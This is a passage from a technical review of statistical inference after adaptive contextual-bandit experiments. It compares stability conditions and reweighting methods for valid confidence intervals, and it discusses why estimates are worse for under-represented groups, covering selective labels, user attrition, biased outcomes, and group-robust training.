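in average absolute value. Here $p_{a,t}$ is the propensity in round $t$, $r_{a,t}$ is a sequence of positive numbers that is the same in every run, and $\rho_a$ is a fixed function of the context. In words, the inverse propensity in each context, after rescaling, must approach the same limit in every run. If propensities stay above a constant, $r_{a,t}$ can be 1 and $\rho_a$ is one over the limiting propensity. If the learner tries a poor arm with probability $1/\sqrt t$, then $r_{a,t}=1/\sqrt t$ and $\rho_a=1$. Clipped LinUCB fails the condition in the example because the inverse propensity at −4 approaches 1.01 in some runs and 100 in others.

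Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, the weighted estimate is asymptotically normal. The minimum propensity may fall like $t^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ below 1, provided that $r_{a,t}$ falls at the same rate. For a weighted regression, the estimated variance is

$$\hat V_a=A^{-1}\Big(\sum_s w_s^2\,(r_s-x_s^\top\hat\theta_a)^2\,x_sx_s^\top\Big)A^{-1},\qquad A=\sum_s w_s x_s x_s^\top,$$

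where the sums run over the observations of arm $a$. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator. The scaling sequence cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. Unlike the squared-weight formula suggested earlier for BLTS, this one uses each observation's own residual and does not assume equal noise in all contexts. The theorem does not cover the pooled weights of BLTS.

Guo and Xu proved that several kinds of policy satisfy the condition:

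- Versions of ε-greedy selection, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling that ignore the context satisfy it if one arm is strictly best and the minimum propensity falls slowly enough.
- Contextual policies satisfy it if they have a constant minimum propensity and their probabilities change smoothly enough with the estimates. An example is the softmax rule, which chooses arm $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{x^\top\hat\theta_a/\gamma}$, with a sufficiently high temperature $\gamma$.
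- Policies based on the *weighted* estimates satisfy it under mild conditions, including the ε-greedy learner of Chen and colleagues. The weighted estimates converge to the same values whatever the policy does, so the feedback loop cannot produce two states.

The last result is another reason to use the weights inside the learner. In the example, a learner with a constant floor and weighted slopes would always end up with the better arm at −4, which makes the data easier to analyse but does not raise the reward.

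Smoothing the policy can make it choose poorly. For the same example with unlimited data, a softmax rule on unweighted slopes with a temperature of 0.1 and a floor of 0.01 still has two stable states. At a temperature of 1 it has only one, but it then chooses the better arm with probability 0.58 at −4 and 0.48 at 1, which is close to choosing at random.

Stability is easier to achieve when the reward model is correct. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses an older definition of stability for bandits without contexts, which requires the number of times the learner tries each arm to stay close to a fixed benchmark. Several upper-confidence-bound algorithms satisfy it, and *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) cites a proof that LinUCB satisfies a similar condition in linear contextual bandits. Guo and Xu's example violates the linear model, so it is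 consistent with this result. However, low regret does not guarantee stability. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) examines algorithms that have the best possible worst-case regret but are unstable even without contexts.

### Coverage in simulations

Guo and Xu tested their intervals in five artificial environments, again with 2,500 runs of up to 10,000 rounds. They used policies that satisfy their condition, so the results do not show how the intervals perform after LinUCB. For the best linear approximation, 95% intervals covered the truth in 93% to 95% of runs under random choice and two softmax policies. Under a context-free ε-greedy policy whose floor fell like $1/\sqrt t$, the intervals covered the truth slightly too rarely in two environments and too often in another. In two of the environments, this policy's estimates also had ten to a hundred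 times the variance of those from the other policies.

In a second test, Guo and Xu used data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of a phone app that could send activity suggestions up to five times a day. They wanted to estimate how a participant's accumulated burden from earlier suggestions changes the effect of a new one. They drew contexts at random from the pooled records of 37 participants, simulated step counts from a model fitted to the trial, and added measurement error to the burden score. After 10,000 rounds, the 95% intervals had the following coverage over 2,000 runs.

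| Policy | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 94.6% |
| Softmax with ridge regression | 94.6% |
| Softmax with stochastic gradient descent | 95.1% |
| Context-free ε-greedy | 94.7% |

All four figures are within simulation error of 95%. When Guo and Xu raised the variance of the measurement error from 0.1 to 0.5, the intervals widened and coverage stayed close to 95%.

The set-up was favourable in several ways. The three adaptive policies kept every propensity at or above 0.2, so no weight exceeded 5. Each round drew a new context, including the burden score, regardless of the algorithm's earlier choices. In a real trial, sending more suggestions would raise the burden, and repeated observations of one person would be related. The standard errors also used the true burden scores, which exist only in a simulation. Guo and Xu give a version for real data, but these coverage figures do not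 come from it.

### Weighting the rounds a second time

Hadad and colleagues leave the policy alone and change how the analyst averages the data. They start with an unbiased score $\Gamma_t$ for each round, such as the inverse-propensity or doubly robust score, and compute

$$\hat\mu_h=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

The second weight $h_t$ depends only on earlier data. Without contexts, and with a good prediction of the arm's mean, the variance of $\Gamma_t$ is about $\sigma^2/p_t$. If $h_t=\sqrt{p_t}$, each product $h_t\Gamma_t$ has variance of about $\sigma^2$ whatever the policy did, so the total variance of the numerator is about the same in every run.

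In the two-stage trial, the second weight is 0.71 in the first half, then 0.95 if arm 1 is ahead or 0.32 if it is behind. After 10,000 rounds, the standard error is 0.012 if arm 1 was ahead and 0.020 if it was behind, compared with 0.012 and 0.024 without the second weight. With the second weight, the error divided by its standard error is asymptotically normal. But the estimate has a small bias of about −0.0015, a little over half that of the plain mean, because the denominator also depends on chance results early in the trial.

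Hadad and colleagues also propose a "two-point" scheme designed for Thompson sampling. It averages the weights suited to two possible futures for the arm, one in which its propensity stays near 1 and one in which it falls as fast as the floor permits. The average uses the current propensity as the probability that the arm is best. In their simulations with up to 100,000 rounds, the scheme gave smaller errors and narrower intervals than the square-root weights, and both had roughly correct coverage. The normal approximation worked even when the worst of three arms had only about 50 observations. Ordinary intervals around the sample mean contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were similar or identical.

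The method needs known propensities that fall no faster than $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. It does not work if the learner tries an arm only finitely many times. Hadad and colleagues also warn that the estimated propensities Dimakopoulou and colleagues proposed for deterministic algorithms do not guarantee normally distributed estimates. For such algorithms, they point to *confidence sequences*, whose intervals around the plain mean remain valid at every round and under any stopping rule. These intervals need a known bound on the rewards or their variance and are often wide.

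In a contextual bandit, the same round can be noisy for one kind of person and precise for another. The square-root and inverse multipliers of Zhan and colleagues, described in the last section, give each round a single weight based on the inverse propensity averaged over contexts. Zhan and colleagues also propose weights that depend on the context, so that a late observation is weighted down only if the arm has become rare in that context. On 86 classification datasets, the contextual weights clearly reduced the typical error compared with one weight per round.

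Better estimates did not always come with better confidence intervals. Zhan and colleagues simulated a four-armed bandit and estimated how much the best contextual policy gains over the best single arm. Both kinds of second weight had correct coverage when the arms differed, but only the weights that ignored the context did when all arms were equally good. Their theorem for contextual weights requires products of inverse propensities from different contexts and arms to stabilize, which is a stricter condition than the one for a single weight per round. The theorems also cover only the square-root weights, although the inverse weights usually had smaller errors.

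Even with their single weight per round, the theorem applies only if the policy is stable. The weight evens out an average of inverse propensities, but the actual variance also depends on whether the low propensities occur in contexts with noisy rewards or poor predictions. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) instead estimates the standard deviation of each round's score from past data and divides the score by it. Its conditions limit how fast exploration may fall and how complicated the policies may be. Guo and Xu tested this method, Zhan and colleagues' method and their own on policy-value estimates, and all three had coverage close to the target.

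### Policies that never settle

The choice of a second weight is more restricted when the regression is misspecified. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) stabilises the variance by weighting each observation by the inverse square root of its propensity. This works if the model is correct. In the example with contexts −4 and 1, however, these weights would give the better arm a slope of −0.121 in one state and 0.115 in the other, instead of −0.088 in both.

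Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2025) solve this in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* with two separate weights. The full inverse-propensity weight keeps the target fixed. A second weight, chosen before the round's context arrives, evens out the variance. Since it is the same for all contexts in that round, it cannot change their relative importance. With several coefficients, the second weight is a matrix, the inverse square root of the estimated variance of that round's weighted term in the estimating equation.

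Estimating this variance is difficult because each policy may be used for only one round. Leiner and colleagues calculate it from the known propensities, a sample of contexts, and flexible models of the reward's mean and variance. The target can be a simple regression, but the flexible models must converge to the truth. The contexts must come from a separate dataset or a held-out part of the experiment. The printed variance formula also needs a correction because, for the plain weighted regression, it includes the noise in the reward but omits the simple model's squared error, which comes from misspecification.

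They tested the method on records of osteoarthritis patients, adding hypothetical treatments and simulated effects. Several treatments were equally good, so a policy was unlikely to settle on one. Their 90% intervals had correct coverage with every assignment rule. Guo and Xu's intervals needed many more observations to reach 90% coverage, and did not reach it under Thompson sampling. The test did not meet the conditions of Guo and Xu's theorem, so the two sets of results are compatible.

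| Method | What it estimates | Must the policy settle? | How fast may propensities fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Xu | Best linear fit, policy value and similar targets | Yes | $t^{-\alpha}$, $\alpha<1$ |
| Hadad and colleagues | Mean reward of an arm, without contexts | No | $t^{-\alpha}$, $\alpha<1$ |
| Zhan and colleagues | Value of a policy | Yes | $t^{-\alpha}$, $\alpha<1/2$ |
| Leiner and colleagues | Best fit under a fixed policy | No | Not at all: constant floor |

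All four methods assume that contexts and potential rewards have the same distribution in every round. For an experimenter who can choose the policy in advance, the simplest option is a constant floor with a smooth or context-free rule, which allows Guo and Xu's intervals without extra data or a second model. An analyst who receives data from an unstable policy with a constant floor needs something like the method of Leiner and colleagues.

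*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) avoids importance weights and stability conditions. The method fits a simulator of the bandit's environment to the data, uses it to estimate the value of an adaptive policy, and widens the interval to allow for errors in the simulator. It can evaluate any policy that a computer can run, even one that behaves differently from run to run. The guarantee holds for rewards from a known parametric family or with sub-Gaussian noise. The intervals are for a policy's average reward, not for a regression coefficient.

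## Why are estimates worse for under-represented groups?

A learner has fewer observations of an under-represented group, so its estimates for that group are noisier. If it fits one model to everyone, the estimates are also biased towards the majority's values. In a bandit, both errors can last, because a low estimate can keep the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. More data on the group reduces these errors, but not those that arise because the recorded features predict less well for the group or because the recorded outcome is biased.

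### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error for a group $g$ into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g .$$

The difference in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the recorded features would make. Bias is the error caused by the difference between that best prediction and the learner's typical prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is the error caused by predictions changing between training sets.

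In the two-group example, the learner had 720 observations of an arm from group A and 20 from group B, with mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. If each reward is either 1 or 0, the noise under squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both groups. The other two parts of the error depend on the model.

| Model | Squared bias, A | Variance, A | Squared bias, B | Variance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean for everyone | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.151 | 0.0003 |
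| The same, with inverse-propensity weights | 0.0064 | 0.0006 | 0.102 | 0.0006 |
| A separate mean for each group | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0105 |

Estimating a separate mean for each group removes the bias, but the standard error is then √(0.21/720) ≈ 0.017 for group A and √(0.21/20) ≈ 0.102 for group B. A rough 95% interval for group B runs from 0.10 to 0.50. Inverse-propensity weights change neither standard error. Every observation from group B has the same weight of 10, so the group's weighted average equals its plain average.

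If the learner collected 100 times as much data with the same mix of people, all the variances would fall by a factor of 100 and the biases would stay the same. The bias of the shared mean depends on the mix. With 720 observations per group, the unweighted mean would be 0.5, which is off by 0.2 for both groups.

Imprecise estimates can lead the learner to choose the wrong arm. Suppose it knows that another arm yields 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B, so the first arm is better by 0.1 in both groups. If the learner estimates a separate mean for each group, its estimate for group B falls below 0.2 in about 11% of runs, and it then picks the worse arm. The estimate for group A would have to be almost six standard errors too low to cause the same mistake.

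An under-represented group can have lower error than a larger one if its outcomes are less noisy. Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted whether people earn over $50,000 from 32,561 census records, about a third of which describe women. The model made fewer errors overall for women than for men, and one estimate of the noise was 4% to 7% for women and 10% to 19% for men. In a second test, on deaths among intensive-care patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they were only 3.4% of the sample. More data on a small group would still usually improve its predictions.

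In the census data, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners whom the model classed as low earners) shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. From the fitted curves, Chen, Johansson and Sontag estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suspect that the recorded features explain men's salaries better than women's in these jobs, a problem that more records with the same features would not fix.

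### One model for everyone, or one per group?

A shared model fits the group that supplies most of the data more closely than it fits the others. *QTcNet*, a model that measures an interval in the heartbeat from electrocardiograms, had two sources of training data. As one source came to dominate the training set, accuracy improved only on that source, and the average error on recordings annotated by experts began to rise. The final training set had 60,150 recordings from each source.

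Separate models avoid this pull but can't use what the groups have in common. In preliminary tests by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, fitting a separate classifier for each group raised the error rate for both groups. In the two-group example, the shared mean is the better estimate for group B if the groups' true means differ by less than about 0.10, because its bias is then smaller than the noise in 20 observations. The true difference is 0.4, so separate means are much better here, but 20 observations aren't enough to be sure which case applies.

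*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) shows that this choice is hard for bandits too. It compares the regret of minority users when LinUCB learns from everyone with their regret when it learns from the minority alone. Either can be lower, depending on the problem. The paper proves that no algorithm can come close to the lower of the two in every case. The ratio of an algorithm's regret to that lower value can grow as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

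There is an intermediate option, which is to share some coefficients and keep others separate. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work out a linear model in which two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error for group $g$ is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n_g}+O\!\left(\frac dn\right)\right),$$

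where $n_g$ is the number of observations from the group, $n$ the total number and $d$ the number of features. The majority's data help to estimate the slopes, but only the group's own data help to estimate its intercept.

### How fast does the error fall with more examples?

Rolf and colleagues generalised this to a formula with two sources of improvement:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + c_g .$$

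The first term falls as the group's own examples increase, the second falls as the total number of examples increases, and the constant $c_g$ does not change with the amount of data. The researchers divided each of five datasets into two groups and trained models on samples of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. They added runs in which the total size also varied, then fitted the formula to the models' errors. The table shows how much of the first term would remain if the group had ten times as many examples.

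| Task | Group | Fitted exponent $p_g$ | First term remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images as air or land | Animals | 0.47 | 34% |
| Detecting malignant skin lesions | Patients aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 63% |
| Predicting who completes an online course | Students with at most secondary education | 0.14 | 72% |
| Predicting book ratings | Reviews of history books | 0.074 | 84% |
| Predicting income | Women | 0.018 | 96% |

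The squared error of a simple average has an exponent of 1, so ten times as many examples would leave only 10% of the variance. The improvement was much slower in all five tasks. In the last three, the fitted error depended more on the total number of examples than on the number from the group. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the parameters literally, since quite different values can fit the same data.

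Adding data can also make results worse, which the formula does not account for. Of the 16,965 skin images in the full training set, 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving this study out raised the score for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) explains why a group's share sometimes matters so little. Alloula, Jones and colleagues trained models on random samples of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then retrained the last layer on datasets of a fixed size in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when this second dataset contained none of them as when it contained only them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the second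 dataset had none from that source. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the original model's accuracy on the group consistently predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

The difference between the model's internal representations of the groups did predict it. Among cases with the same label, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a case's representation falls in any given region. Alloula and colleagues proved that changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, a group's accuracy can rise or fall by at most two percentage points. When the model represents two groups almost identically, examples from one are about as informative as examples from the other.

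In the main experiments, the original models had already been trained on data from some members of every group, so a group's absence from the second dataset was less serious. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch or retrained all layers, they found the same pattern, but the effects were up to ten times as large. A bandit that starts with no data on a group is closer to a model trained from scratch.

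### Precision for individual patients

Medical researchers have begun to calculate this imprecision before they collect data. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) took the features of 20,413 real patients, assumed a plausible logistic regression for the risk of acute kidney injury in intensive care, and calculated how wide the 95% interval for each patient's risk would be with smaller samples.

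With 795 patients and ethnicity in the model, the average interval was 0.35 wide for Asian patients and 0.13 for White patients. The average probability of putting a patient on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold for treatment was 19% for Asian patients and 10% for White patients. In a sample of this size, about 20 patients would be Asian and 575 White. The average width over all patients was 0.17, which hides the wider intervals for Asian patients because 72% of all patients were White.

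When Riley and colleagues left ethnicity out and assumed a sample of 511, the average interval width was 0.17 for both groups. The predictions could still be worse for one group than the other. If risk differs between ethnic groups with the same recorded features, leaving ethnicity out biases the predictions, and the intervals don't account for that bias.

The gap in error is smaller when the minority group is larger. The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* considers a breast cancer model with 920 participants, 26% of them premenopausal. The expected average error from estimation was 0.032 for premenopausal women and 0.027 for postmenopausal women.

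### A low estimate can prevent its own correction

These studies use fixed training sets, but a bandit's estimates determine what data it gets next, so an unlucky sample can affect the data it collects later. Overestimates correct themselves, as shown earlier. But in the 11% of runs in which group B's estimate falls below 0.2, a greedy learner switches group B to the other arm and never tries the better one on them again. Members of group B then lose an average of 0.1 each, however long the learner runs.

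Continued exploration prevents this, but the correction is slow for a small group. If group B makes up a fifth of arrivals and the arm keeps its propensity of 0.1, the learner gets one new observation of the arm from group B per 50 arrivals. At that rate, it needs 36,000 arrivals to estimate group B's mean as precisely as it estimated group A's after 1,000. The initial batch in the simulation by Dimakopoulou and colleagues caused a similar delay.

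Komiyama and Noda (2020) proved in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* that this can make discrimination permanent without any prejudice. In their model, the arms are job candidates. Firms hire one after another, share data on past hires, and predict skill with a separate ridge regression for each group. Each firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The two groups are identical, but the firms don't know this.

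If each firm sees one candidate from each group, underestimation of the minority group corrects itself. Eventually a firm sees a weak majority candidate and hires the minority candidate, which improves the data. This correction can fail when each firm sees one minority candidate and more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates, where $N$ is the number of firms. With a million firms, that means an underrated minority candidate must compete with the best of 20 majority candidates. If each majority candidate has a one-in-two chance of being weak, the chance that all 20 are weak is about one in a million.

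Komiyama and Noda show, for a single feature, that firms then have a substantial probability of never hiring a minority worker after the initial phase. This probability falls no faster than an inverse power of $\log N$. If this happened, firms would miss the best candidate in about one round in 21, so regret grows almost in proportion to the number of hires. The proof assumes that firms hire greedily. An uncertainty bonus like LinUCB's prevents the permanent error.

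A small group can also slow down learning for everyone. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), Thompson sampling chooses among classifiers while cases from two subgroups arrive. Its regret after 50,000 rounds rose as the smaller subgroup's share fell from 50% to 1%, except for a small dip on two datasets.

### Outcomes that only accepted people have

In some decisions, one of the two choices yields no information about the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have missed the hearing. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed, so the observed outcomes are not a random sample of the population.

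Some invented figures for a lender show how this can hide unfairness.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Approved | 640 | 40 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid (unobserved) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all reliable applicants who were refused | 14% | 73% |

The lender's records show the same repayment rate for both groups, so a model that predicts 90% for everyone looks equally accurate in both. But the lender refused almost three quarters of the reliable applicants in group B. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that tests on approved applicants give systematically wrong estimates of lending models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

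Inverse-propensity weights can correct for selective labels only if overlap holds and nothing unrecorded, such as a judge's impression of the defendant, influenced the decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses predicting the missing outcomes instead. Such a predictor has to learn from people who were accepted, so it is least reliable for groups that the lender usually refused. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes ongoing work on better ways to evaluate decisions with such data.

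### Groups that leave

The people themselves can also end the supply of data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service, such as speech recognition, whose users are more likely to leave when it works badly for them. The number of users from group $k$ changes from round to round as

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k ,$$

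where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ the fraction who stay and $b_k$ the number of new users. If the fraction who leave equals the error rate, the group settles at $b_k/R_k$ users. With equal numbers of new users, a group with a 40% error rate ends up a quarter the size of a group with a 10% error rate. The service then retrains on data with fewer people from the first group, which can raise their error further.

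A group can become under-represented even when the groups start out equal. In one example, a service gives everyone the same number $\theta$, and a user who wants $z$ has loss $(\theta-z)^2$. Users in one group want −1 and those in the other want 1. Each round, a fraction $e^{-R_k}$ of group $k$ stays, where $R_k$ is the group's loss. When the groups are the same size, the best $\theta$ is 0 and both have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, $\theta$ moves towards the value it wants, so its loss falls and more of its users stay. Near the balanced state, the imbalance grows by about 10% per round. Eventually $\theta$ is close to what one group wants, and about 98% of the other group's users leave each round.

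Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier with similar accuracy on two groups of equal size. After 500 rounds, almost no users from one group remained. In a bandit, this loop would add to the previous one. The learner would rarely try an arm on the group, and fewer people from the group would arrive.

### What counts as unfair?

These studies use different definitions of unfairness.

- **Unequal error.** Chen, Johansson and Sontag measure the difference between groups in error rates. Hashimoto and colleagues look at the loss of the worst-off group.
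- **Wrongly refused opportunities.** In Komiyama and Noda's model, the harm is that firms pass over minority workers who are the best candidates.
- **Unequal reward.** *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) compares the average rewards that a policy gives to different groups. On income data with two gender groups, random choices gave average rewards of 0.498 and 0.501. An optimised policy raised them to 0.902 and 0.737, so both groups gained but the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.165.
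- **Unequal costs of exploration.** According to *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021), a policy with the lowest total regret tries doubtful arms mainly on the groups whose best available arm is worst, since they lose least by it. The most disadvantaged groups can then gain nothing from sharing data, while the most advantaged gain the most.

More data helps with only some of these problems. In the two-group example, enough observations would make the estimates for group B precise and prevent the learner from wrongly dropping the arm. But if this arm is best for both groups, group A still gets an average reward of 0.7 and group B 0.3, and statistics can't determine whether that gap is unfair.

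The definition also affects representation over time. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that rules that look fair in each round can worsen a group's representation. Equalising losses keeps the groups' shares stable if people leave because of losses, but not if they leave for another reason.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

The errors discussed so far are in predicting the recorded outcome, but that outcome can itself misrepresent a group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The algorithm predicts health costs as a stand-in for health needs, but because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker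 than White patients with the same risk score. This is unfair because sick people miss out on care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm could do this even if it predicted costs perfectly for both groups. In the two-group example, suppose the system records only 80% of group B's successes, so the recorded mean is 0.24 instead of 0.30. With 20 observations, the 95% interval is so wide that it would usually include the true value. With 2,000, it runs from about 0.22 to 0.26, so the additional data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Inverse-propensity weights don't correct this error, because they change how much each recorded outcome counts, not the outcome itself.

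The three-part decomposition cannot detect bias in the recorded labels, because it measures error against those same labels. Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly exclude historical label bias from their scope. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out may require a specially designed experiment or, under some assumptions, a comparison with another measure of the patients' health.

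## What helps an under-represented group: reweighting or more data?

Reweighting helps an under-represented group when one simple model has to serve everyone, because the weights determine which groups the model fits well. But weights add no information, so an imprecise estimate for a group stays imprecise until the learner gets more observations of that group or of people who respond in the same way. The learner can get them by trying an arm more often on the group, recruiting more of its members, or using old records. However, exploration lowers the reward some people get, and recruits or the people in old records may not resemble those the learner will serve.

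### Weights for contexts that rarely arrive

Inverse-propensity weights correct for the learner's choice of arms, but not for who arrives. An analyst can correct for who arrives with a context-frequency weight, the ratio of target to observed context frequencies. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe it as a common correction when both populations cover the same range of contexts. This weight cannot help a group from which nobody has arrived, and the analyst has to know the target frequencies, for example from an enrolment list or a census.

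In the two-group example, the learner has 720 observations of an arm from group A and 20 from group B, with mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the single weighted mean for each of three target populations.

| Group B's share of the target | Estimate | Error for A | Error for B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as among arrivals | 0.62 | −0.08 | +0.32 | 346 |
| 50%, equal weight per group | 0.50 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 78 |
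| 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | 20 |

Equal group weights give 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. They distribute the error evenly, and the estimate becomes much noisier.

The choice between these targets is partly a value judgement. Suppose another arm yields 0.55 for everyone and the learner must choose one arm for all. With the first target, it keeps the original arm, so group A gets 0.7, group B gets 0.3 and the average is 0.62. With equal group weights, it switches and everyone gets 0.55. Group B gains 0.25 per person, but the overall average falls by 0.07.

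The choice of target population matters less if the model has a separate mean for each group. The model then assigns the original arm to group A and the other arm to group B, for an average of 0.67, without a loss to either group. The choice matters again if the model is too simple in some other way, such as having a shared slope that fits only one group.

### Weights can fade in flexible models

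A very flexible model can make the weights irrelevant. If a neural network fits every training example exactly, each squared error is zero, so the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights are.

Classification differs slightly because the usual loss never quite reaches zero. Byrd and Lipton start from a known result about linear classifiers. If a line can separate the two classes, gradient descent gradually turns the classifier towards the line with the widest margin. That line depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

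To see whether the same happens in practical networks, they trained one to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with errors on one class counting up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The weighting had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. They also trained nine networks for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote for each weighting. The votes for different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while individual networks with the same weighting but different random starting values agreed on 78%. A penalty on large coefficients restored some of the weighting's effect, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the phenomenon in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep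 learning*.

This is not a problem for BLTS, because its linear model has too few coefficients to fit every noisy reward. But if a bandit trains a neural network until the network fits its past rewards, the inverse-propensity weights could lose their effect too. Byrd and Lipton raise this concern for learning from logged decisions, although their experiments used only class weights.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights help early in training by analysing a simplified network that learns each distinction between classes at a speed proportional to the strength of that distinction in the data. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about $\sqrt R$ times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency make the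 speeds equal. In a test on handwritten digits, with 100 images of each common class and 10 of each rare one, the network without weights distinguished the two common classes by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Stopping early therefore keeps the benefit, but Byrd and Lipton point out that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop.

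An alternative is to discard examples from the larger group, which did change the network's predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews other tests. In one, which used very flexible models, discarding majority examples gave low error for the minority, while upweighting the minority failed. A later comparison found both methods competitive on common benchmarks. For a simple average, discarding loses precision. Reducing group A to 20 observations in the two-group example also gives an estimate of 0.5, but with the precision of 40 observations instead of the 78 obtained with weighting.

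### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of fixing the group weights in advance, a learner can adjust them during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid \text{group } g\big].$$

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it in proportion to $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on an example from the group and $\eta$ is a step size. Each group combines a label with a feature that is misleadingly correlated with it. On photographs of celebrities, for example, the task was to recognise hair colour, and blond men were the rarest group. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, after the researchers tuned the penalty on large coefficients and the length of training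 for each method.

| Task | Smallest group | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Equal group weights worked nearly as well on the images but failed on the sentences, where they seem to have emphasised the rare group too much and harmed the others.

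The tuning was essential because, with standard settings, the networks fitted almost all training examples. On hair colour, both ordinary and worst-group training then reached 41.1% accuracy for the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large coefficients raised worst-group training to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. The penalty stops the network from fitting every example, so the choice of which group to prioritise starts to affect the result. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a later method of the same kind, treats this penalty as part of the method and recommends starting to reweight only after an initial phase of training, because early losses are weak evidence of which groups are difficult.

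Worst-group training can also give a group too much weight, because a group's loss includes noise that no model can remove. If a single mean is used for both groups in our example and their rewards are equally noisy, the method gives 0.5. If group B's noise variance is 0.08 higher, the estimate moves to 0.4. This makes group A's predictions worse, even though group B's extra error comes from noise rather than a poor fit.

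### Weights that depend on the outcome

Some fairness software uses a different kind of weight, and it can harm the group it is meant to help. The method of Kamiran and Calders weights each training example by

$$\frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})},$$

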